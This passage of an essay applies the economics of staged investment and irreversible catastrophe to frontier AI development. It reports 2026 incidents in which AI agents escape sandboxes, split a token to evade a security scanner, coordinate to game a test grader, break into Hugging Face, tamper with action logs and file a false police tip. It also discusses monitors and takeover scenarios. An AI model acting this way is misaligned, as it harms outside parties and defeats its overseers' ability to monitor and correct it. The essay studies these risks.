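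AI companies have little reason to spend this much themselves. Jones writes that their actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people outside the decision, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Limited liability explains only part of the problem, since it does not protect a company's owners from dying in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But each owner bears only their own share of the loss. By Jones's figure, a 1 percent risk of dying is equivalent to a $100,000 loss for a typical American. Someone whose shares in an AI company might gain millions could accept that risk, although wealthy people usually put a higher dollar value on their own safety. Most people would bear the same risk without owning any shares.

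Häggström compares frontier AI development to a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström admits that medical-style consent would not work, because giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. He therefore calls for collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risks of AI.

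### Which AI harms have a ceiling

Some harms are small enough for the developer to absorb. A training run may produce a useless model, or a new product may make costly mistakes in a customer's accounts. The developer loses money, compensates any affected customer and tries again. Staged investment works here much as it does for a drug company. How much a developer can absorb depends on its size, since a lawsuit that a large company could settle might bankrupt a start-up. Whether the developer bears the loss also depends on the courts, because a developer does not pay for damage that nobody can trace to it.

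Other harms would ruin the developer but not society. Criminals might use AI to shut down hospitals across a country or to create a dangerous virus. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people, and their deaths cannot be undone, but governments survived and could prepare better for the next pandemic. Limited liability distorts decisions most for harms on this scale, because society still functions and is left to bear the losses. Compulsory insurance, larger financial reserves or taxes could make the developer take more of the harm into account.

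Nobody could absorb human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because no insurer could pay such a claim and no court would be left to order compensation. Jones's valuation can help decide how much to spend on prevention, but nobody could pay that sum afterwards. The first condition of staged investment therefore fails for any stage with a real chance of causing such a loss, even if the stage itself costs very little.

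A developer may not know in advance which of these harms a new model could cause. Weitzman's comparison of climate change with two other dangers shows what kind of evidence could help. Evolution has already tested countless genetic changes, which gives some reason to doubt that genetically modified crops will overrun wild plants. Scientists know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a major asteroid impact is extremely unlikely. Weitzman had neither kind of reassurance about rapid warming. The 2009 article also lists "runaway computer systems" as a possible catastrophe, although Weitzman thought at the time that climate change was the greater worry.

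AI systems more capable than people have no evolutionary history and no record of past accidents. Evidence that their harms are bounded would have to come from tests or from understanding how the systems work. Häggström argues that developers should have to produce this evidence before they release a model.

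## Failures that end the learning process

In Pindyck's two-phase project, a firm that gets bad news loses $1 and survives to act on it. Staged investment depends on errors like this, which are small enough to survive and inform the investor's next decision, whereas an irreversible failure leaves nobody to use the information it produces.

Economists distinguished early between temporary and permanent catastrophes. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) treats a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. The reduction may be temporary after radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant. But if people accidentally use up a resource that has no substitute, the catastrophe ends the planning horizon, and there is no later period in which to apply the lesson.

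### Surviving many stages

An ordinary investor who loses a small stake at one stage can still go on to the next, but an irreversible failure rules out all later stages. The risk of such a failure accumulates, so a level that may look acceptable for one stage can be too high for many. If the risk is 1 percent per stage, the chance of surviving n stages is 0.99 to the power of n, which is 61 percent for 50 stages and 37 percent for 100. A 90 percent chance of surviving 100 stages would require a risk of about 0.1 percent per stage.

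If the risk per stage never falls, failure is certain in the long run. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten stages, the chance of never failing is about 82 percent. More than half of the 18 percent chance of failure comes from the first ten stages, before learning has reduced the risk. The developer also has to work out how to reduce the risk by learning only from stages that went well, because a failure ends the process.

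### The danger of staying and the danger of advancing

The hazard of a catastrophe is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month comes to 0.12 after a year. If the total is H, the probability that the catastrophe has happened is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent in this example.

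An article on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the two to the choices of a patient with severe heart disease, who can live with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that keeps accumulating or have bypass surgery, which carries a much larger risk all at once.

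For AI, Gan treats the danger of having a model of a given capability in use as state hazard, and the danger of training a stronger model as step hazard. Suppose that state hazard is 0.005 a month and that going from today's models to a much more capable system has a total step hazard of 0.10.

| | One step, 12 months | Twelve steps, 12 months | Twelve steps, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
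| Step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Splitting the same distance into twelve smaller steps doesn't change the total step hazard, because each step carries a twelfth of it. Going more slowly increases the overall hazard, because the developer covers the same distance but spends an extra year exposed to the state hazard. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

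Slowing down helps only if people use the time to reduce the hazards. In the table, the 24-month path becomes safer than the 12-month path if work done during those 24 months lowers its total hazard by more than 27 percent. Gan's model includes this effect by treating safety research as a stock of knowledge that protects every later AI model. Bostrom cites a simpler model by Binder (2021), in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If a launch has an 80 percent chance of going safely today and a year's work would raise this to 82 percent, waiting a year improves the chance of survival as long as the background hazard is below about 2.4 percent a year.

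Comparing the two hazards is a matter of judgement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI. Someone who agrees can accept the extra state risk that comes with going slowly.

The table also assumes that the hazard of each step depends only on the distance covered. This rules out any benefit from learning between steps, which is the purpose of staged investment. To see when small steps help, we need to specify more precisely where the danger lies.

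### An unknown threshold

Suppose a developer raises the capability of its AI systems from 0 towards 1, and people permanently lose control once capability passes a certain threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the developer treats every point between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If nothing warns the developer before it crosses the threshold, advancing from 0 to level x has probability x of causing permanent loss of control.

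Dividing the advance into steps does not help. If the developer goes to 0.5 in five equal steps, the first fails with a chance of 10 percent. If it succeeds, the threshold must lie in the remaining 0.9, so the second step fails with a chance of 0.1/0.9, or 11 percent. The next three have chances of 12.5, 14.3 and 16.7 percent. The chance of surviving all five is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2,

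the same as for a single leap. The developer does learn something at each step, because it can rule out the range it has already covered. But the threshold must then lie in a smaller range, so the next step of the same size is more dangerous than the last. If there is only a 20 percent chance that any threshold exists, the chance of failing falls to a fifth of x, and the number of steps still makes no difference.

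The right to stop is worth nothing here either, because the developer can choose its stopping point at the start and will have no reason to change it. Suppose the developer's gain equals the level it reaches and a failure destroys the gain. Aiming for level x is then worth x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at 0.5. A developer that reaches 0.5 safely should still stop there, because continuing to 0.6 has an 80 percent chance of success and is worth only 0.48. If failure also did further harm equal to half of the largest possible gain, the developer should aim for only 0.25. If the further harm equaled the largest possible gain, it should not start.

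Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, report the same result for resources such as groundwater, where drawing the stock below some unknown level may trigger a disaster. The manager learns more about the threshold as the stock falls, but the original plan already allows for this, so only the disaster itself would give a reason to change it.

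### Warnings before the threshold

Small steps help if trouble becomes visible before the threshold. The warning interval, of width w, is the range of capability just below the threshold in which trouble is visible and still survivable. The developer advances in steps of size s, checks for trouble before each one, and stops if it finds any.

The last check before the threshold takes place somewhere between 0 and s short of it, with every distance equally likely. The developer sees the trouble in time if that distance is no more than w. The chance of a warning in time is therefore

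- w/s if s is larger than w;
- 1 if s is equal to w or smaller.

For a warning interval of 0.05, this gives the following results.

| Step size | Checks needed to cover the whole range | Trouble seen in time | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100% | 0% |

Halving the step doubles the chance of a warning until the step fits inside the warning interval. If the developer's checks never miss anything, the best step is exactly as long as that interval, because smaller steps only add time. If each step takes a month and state hazard is 0.005 a month, a path of 20 steps adds a risk of up to 10 percent, and a path of 50 steps adds up to 22 percent.

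Nobody knows how wide the warning interval is. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, steps of 0.1 give a warning in time in 55 percent of cases, and steps of 0.01 do so in all cases. If there is a 20 percent chance that trouble comes without warning, no step size can raise the figure above 80 percent. For frontier AI, whether a warning interval exists and how wide it is are empirical questions, and taking small steps is no substitute for answering them.

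### Checks that miss the same things

A developer inside the warning interval may still fail to notice the trouble. Suppose each check detects it half the time and the checks' errors are independent. Five checks inside the interval will then detect it about 97 percent of the time. If the interval is 0.05 wide, fitting in five checks requires steps of 0.01, or up to a hundred checks instead of twenty.

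If the errors are fully shared, so that every check misses the same cases, five checks still detect only 50 percent of dangers. This could happen because the developer uses the same test questions every time, or because a dangerous model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested. Partly shared errors also limit detection. If one danger in ten is of a kind that none of the developer's tests can reveal, the developer will never detect more than 90 percent, however many checks it makes. Two checks that use different methods, each detecting half of the cases with independent errors, would detect 75 percent, more than five checks that all miss the same cases.

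Five clean results look the same to the developer whether the checks' errors are independent or shared. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model is in the warning interval at 10 percent. After five clean checks, this chance should fall to about 0.3 percent if the errors are independent, but only to about 5 percent if they are shared, because the last four checks then add no information. A developer that wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance by a factor of about fifteen.

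### How little a clean record proves

Companies often cite the number of times they have done something without an accident as evidence that it is safe. If the risk of failure were 10 percent each time, a company would have a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trials without one, and if the risk were 5 percent, it would have a 21 percent chance. The usual statistical standard rules out a risk if it would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time, so 30 clean trials rule out only risks above about 9.5 percent. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

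A clean record is still evidence about risk. Someone who starts out considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should, after 30 successes and no failures, put the chance of failure on the next trial at one in 32, or about 3 percent. But they should also expect only about an even chance of getting through another 30 trials without a failure, and about a 5 percent chance that the risk is above 9 percent per trial. These odds hardly matter for a product whose failures cost a few dollars, but they matter a great deal when a failure is irreversible.

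These figures depend on all the trials being alike, which is not true of a developer that keeps building stronger models. In the threshold example, a developer that has taken 30 steps of 0.01 knows only that the threshold is not below 0.3. The risk was 1 percent on the first step and is about 1.4 percent on the 31st. If the developer takes its record as a reason to move faster and jumps from 0.3 to 0.6, the risk is 43 percent.

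### What environmental economists found about caution

Economists who study pollution and fisheries have found that whether a threat of catastrophe should make people more careful depends on the kind of threat. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) works through the possibilities using a fishery, where fish left in the sea produce more fish later.

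Let G(s) be the yearly growth of a fish stock of size s, and r the discount rate. If there is no threat, the owner should keep the stock at the size where G′(s) = r, meaning that one more fish left in the sea adds to growth at the same rate as money earns interest. Now suppose that the stock may suddenly collapse to zero, with a hazard λ that the owner cannot influence. The rule becomes

G′(s) = r + λ,

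so the threat works like a higher interest rate and the owner should fish more. Leaving fish in the sea makes less sense if they may all die anyway. With a simple growth curve, G(s) = s(1 − s), and a discount rate of 5 percent, the best stock is 47.5 percent of its natural maximum if there is no threat. A 5 percent yearly hazard lowers it to 45 percent.

If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the hazard depends on s, and the rule gains another term:

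G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)G(s) / (r + λ(s)).

The new term is negative, because λ falls as s rises, and it favours restraint. Suppose the hazard is again 5 percent at the chosen stock. If every ten percentage points of extra stock reduced the hazard by one point, the owner should keep the stock at about 57 percent. If they reduced it by only a tenth of a point, the best stock would be about 46 percent, which is still less than with no threat. The threat can therefore raise or lower the best stock. Earlier researchers had also found this ambiguity, including Clarke and Reed, whose *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (1994) studied an irreversible catastrophe that more pollution may make more likely.

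A fishery may also suffer lasting damage without losing its whole stock. For example, a coral reef may give way to algae, and the fish that remain then reproduce more slowly. Polasky and colleagues summarise the best response to each kind of threat:

| | Owner cannot influence the hazard | Owner's restraint lowers the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Fish more | Ambiguous |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Fish less |

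Restraint may also stop being worthwhile if chance plays too large a part. Polasky and colleagues describe a model by Brozović and Schlenker in which an ecosystem suffers random shocks. As the shocks grow, the best policy first becomes more cautious and then less so, because restraint eventually does little to keep the system from crossing its threshold.

In models of pollution control, total destruction can call for less caution than severe damage. De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, trace this to the assumption in "doomsday" models that everything after the catastrophe has zero value. If people survive, they have to live with the pollution they have already caused, so the best level of pollution falls towards zero as the possible damage grows, even if nobody can change the chance of the event. If no one survives, a clean environment has no value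 afterwards, so a society that cannot influence the hazard should pollute more while it can. De Zeeuw and Zemel warn policymakers to treat the results of doomsday models with care.

The warning also applies to AI. The model justifies enjoying the benefits of AI now, in expectation of a catastrophe, only if restraint cannot change the hazard. A developer can avoid the step hazard from its own training runs by not advancing, so this argument does not excuse those runs. The argument is stronger for a developer that expects others to take the same step anyway.

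If the danger comes from an unknown threshold, the best policy may be to stay put. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, studied a climate disaster that begins at an unknown level of pollution. They found a range of levels at which a society should hold pollution steady by emitting only as much as nature removes. The earlier example of the developer whose gain equals the level it reaches shows why. Starting from 0, it should stop at 0.5. A developer that has already reached 0.6 should stay there. Going further is too risky, and going back gives up 0.1 without making anyone safer, because the threshold is evidently not below 0.6.

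This advice holds only if staying in the current state is safe. That assumption fits a polluted atmosphere that has not yet crossed its threshold better than it fits a widely used AI model, which may have flaws that appear only after months of use or with a new kind of user. If the state hazard is high enough, going back to an earlier model could be worth the loss.

Polasky and colleagues point out that models based on a hazard rate also leave out learning by experience or experiment. In their fishery model, the owner knows how the hazard depends on the stock and cannot run a small trial to learn more, so the model cannot be used to value a warning.

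## Whether frontier AI gives warning in time

Unlike the owner in the fishery model, AI developers do not know their hazards, so small steps can help them only if there is a warning interval. Evidence on whether one exists, and how wide it is, has to come from how problems with AI models have been discovered so far, and much of it dates from 2026.

### Learning from models in use

OpenAI argues that the best way to learn about AI is to release it in stages, watching how people use each model and applying the lessons to the next. It calls this iterative deployment. In an early statement, OpenAI wrote that a gradual approach would let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

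In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI bases its strategy on the expectation that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, will be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers learn to make the next system safe by studying the current one, though OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It thought developers could prepare for such a jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, so it initially withheld its 2019 model GPT-2.

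In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), now regards the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced and iterative deployment as one of the company's most important discoveries. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

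OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the approach worked. A limited group inside the company was using a model built to work alone for very long periods. One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest rules asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token, so the model split the token in two to hide it from the scanner and put it back together later.

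OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When it replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

This is close to phase one of Pindyck's project. OpenAI accepted a small loss to get information it could not have obtained by waiting, and used that information before giving more people access. The loss was small because few people were using the model and the company was watching it. Even so, OpenAI could not fully reverse it. The company quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a string of later records relied on it.

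Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers can learn much more this way from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed that year, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to make later systems safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

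In staged-investment terms, the models of 2023 were a low-stakes trial that would have gone well whether or not the larger project was going to succeed. If Amodei is right, developers can now learn a lot without training anything stronger, which is a reason to slow down and study. But if, as his reasoning suggests, models teach researchers little until they are almost capable enough to be dangerous, the useful information arrives late, when there is least room for a mistake.

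### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even this information will not be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and made the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers develop and test their safety methods on systems that could not take control from people even if they tried.
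2. The methods must work on the first system that could, because a failure there leaves nobody to correct it.
3. That system will differ from the tested ones in ways that affect whether the methods work.

If all three are true, a good record on earlier systems cannot show that the methods will work when failure becomes irreversible. Drug trials avoid this problem because participants resemble the patients who will later take the drug, and because a bad result harms a limited number of people.

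Anyone who accepts that a permanent takeover is possible will find the first two premises hard to dispute, so the argument turns mainly on the third. A system able to take over has, by definition, an option that the tested systems lacked. A model that cannot seize control might produce the same test results whether or not it would seize control given the chance. The model's behaviour gives no warning interval for a fault of that kind.

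One reply is that progress will be gradual, as OpenAI believes. If capability grows in small steps, the first system that can take over will be only slightly stronger than the last one that could not, and most of what researchers know about the weaker system should also hold for the stronger one. This is reasonable for properties that change smoothly, but behaviour may change abruptly. The sandbox around OpenAI's long-running model had been good enough for earlier models, which gave up too soon to find the sandbox's weakness, but the more persistent model got through in an hour.

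Another reply is that weaker systems already show the faults that matter, in a milder form. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. About ten years ago, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Nobody was at risk, and researchers have been able to study the problem ever since. Anthropic has likewise reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. But researchers have still not solved reward hacking, and OpenAI considers it a main cause of the most serious incident described below.

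In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace at which it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by frontier AI agents. This gives them some reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without people. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

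If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will meet powerful AI through many partial uses and should have time to notice what goes wrong. They also want society to rely on a range of defences, above all resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. This matters for the second premise, because whether a system can take over depends partly on how well others have defended themselves.

Slow adoption gives warning of harms that come through adoption, such as bad medical advice, but not of what a model does inside the company developing it before anyone has adopted it, which is where the trouble started in July 2026.

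### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that acts on its own through software tools. OpenAI has published its own account of the break-in. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

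The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a software flaw to obtain a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each in its own sandbox with no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the safeguards that protect its public products. The most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were unintentionally impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

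The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. Agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to compute the flags without doing the tasks. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so submitting the computed flags would have worked.

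The agents then tried to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it, and some thought Hugging Face might hold useful data. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials online and shared them. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part.

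According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers lost no data. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. The same day, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

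### Seven weeks of signs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report both give dates for the earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
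| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic made Artifactory crash, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
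| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Trouble was therefore visible inside OpenAI for more than six weeks before agents harmed an outside company, which is not an especially short warning. But the information did not reach the people who could have connected the signs. In early July they repaired what looked like a security fault in a software service, and the agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed. Hugging Face, which knew nothing about ExploitGym, noticed the break-in and cut off access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The victim's defences ended the attack, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience.

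OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate is a better guide to how the system would handle a repeat than to how it would handle something new. OpenAI also found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that surround its public products. The test conditions were therefore much more dangerous than ordinary use.

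METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It could not run the main model, and the records were so long that it had to rely on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read them. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of its choices in drafting the report.

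OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model and stopped training it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during all reinforcement learning and testing in which they can use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

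OpenAI made its next commitment on 3 September, when it began a phased release of its new model, Astra, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. This was about six weeks after the alert of 19 July, so OpenAI had time to use what it had learned. Before the release, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability on its own scale. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. At the end of September, OpenAI withdrew its next release over security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

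Six weeks may not always be enough. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal estimate, and he wants the industry to slow down. If it is roughly right, developers have a year or less between an incident that harmed one company and one that could harm most of the world.

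### A false tip to the police

In July Anthropic disclosed that several of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. One uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates how much searching it took to find such cases.

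These incidents were less serious than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of a model, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. In some cases the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector the company built afterwards, which blocks attempts to escape from a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

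On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

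Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A delay of two months matters more when models arrive quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted four new Google models in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks. At that rate, a developer that needed two months to find a fault would release about four more models before finding it. The two-month delay was Anthropic's, however, and there is no evidence that Google takes as long to notice faults. New models are also not always more capable than earlier ones.

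A developer that finds faults slowly needs time between steps, however small the steps are. Suppose that trouble is visible in the three releases before the one that crosses the threshold, and that the developer takes two months to find it. If releases come four months apart, the developer has a year from the first sign, and ten months remain once it finds the fault. If releases come two weeks apart, with steps just as small, a release crosses the threshold six weeks after the first sign, before the developer has found the fault.

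### When models recognise a test

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think they are being tested. Repeated tests of those models can all miss the same problems, so many clean results give little more evidence of safety than one.

Anthropic's tests had the opposite problem, because the models were told they were in a simulation but attacked real targets. To see how much believing this mattered, Anthropic edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still carried out the attack. In that case, at least, a mistaken belief about the setting does not explain the attack.

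OpenAI's agents thought a great deal about their test, and METR found that at least 20 percent of them showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. METR also found false entries in about 7 percent of the records, though these entries were all small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader and showed little sign of wanting to deceive human staff. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered entries in the records it received. If agents can change these records, every later check that relies on them will contain the same errors.

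There are other reasons to expect shared errors. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI trained while the first board was in use. That model's training sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication, so the fault passed from one stage to the next. Developers also increasingly use AI to check AI. METR searched the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the search missed some tampering that METR found by other means. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

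The signs that people noticed in the summer of 2026, however, came from several places. A network tool flagged the scanning, a crash drew attention to Artifactory, and Hugging Face found the break-in through its own defences. None of these depended on a model behaving honestly in a test, and a model that recognises a test still leaves traces when it breaks into a computer. Checks on how a model behaves or what it writes are therefore likely to share errors with each other, but less likely to share them with ordinary computer security. A developer that wants independent evidence needs both, and someone whose job is to combine the results.

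### Which failures have given warning

Cheating on tests, escaping from sandboxes and communicating without permission all appeared in mild forms before they did serious harm. These faults are not limited to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In the one case with a detailed timeline, about six weeks passed between the first sign that staff noticed and the first harm to an outside company. That was long enough for a developer to act, but OpenAI's procedures at the time were too slow.

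Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites gave a weaker kind of warning. The company learned of the false police tip about two months after the harm, which was slight, had occurred. People can learn from warnings this late as long as the mistakes are as small as a message in a spam folder.

Nobody has yet observed a model that hides its aims from people until it is strong enough to succeed, or one that could take control if it tried. Current models may not have such faults, or current tests may be unable to detect them, and the record fits both explanations equally well. The behavior of the agents at OpenAI does not show which is true, because they made little effort to hide from human staff and often wrote down exactly what they were doing. Faster progress could also shorten any warning period. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly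 because AI now helps to build its successors. Developers would then take less time to make advances that once took a year, and would have fewer weeks to notice anything wrong.

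## Stopping after bad news

In June 2026, responders traced network scanning to the ExploitGym agents, but OpenAI let the test continue. Staged investment depends on people stopping after such warnings, and management scholars disagree about what it takes to make a company stop.

### Why companies carry on

The holder of a financial option has an easy decision because they cannot influence the share price, can look it up at any time, and know when the option expires.

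Adner and Levinthal, who argue that flexibility comes from abandoning projects rather than from paying in instalments, point out that a company's own projects lack these features. Working on a project teaches the company about it and also changes what it could become. Suppose a new medical scanner sells badly to hospitals. The team can propose selling it to vets, making it cheaper or giving the engineers another year, because the poor sales show only that this version failed with these customers.

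The philosopher Karl Popper held that a test can prove a scientific theory false but never true. Adner and Levinthal see the reverse in business, where one good result proves that a project can succeed but no result proves that it never will. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

Without proof, people have to negotiate over whether to stop. An executive who oversees twenty projects loses little by ending one, but the manager who runs it may lose a career. Most projects also have no expiry date. A drug company that starts a research project on Monday does not decide again on Tuesday whether to continue. Staff at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

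A company can make itself stop by fixing the project's market, technical goals and deadline at the start, and ending the project if it misses them. But such a strict rule also discards any valuable discovery that the company wasn't looking for. Adner and Levinthal therefore think that options reasoning suits a foreign factory or a licence better than a new technology with many possible uses. A company that wrongly assumes it will stop may start projects that the ordinary NPV rule would have rejected, and lose money on them.

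A frontier AI model is about as open-ended as a project can be. Its developer keeps discovering new capabilities and uses long after training ends.

### Whether the criteria should change

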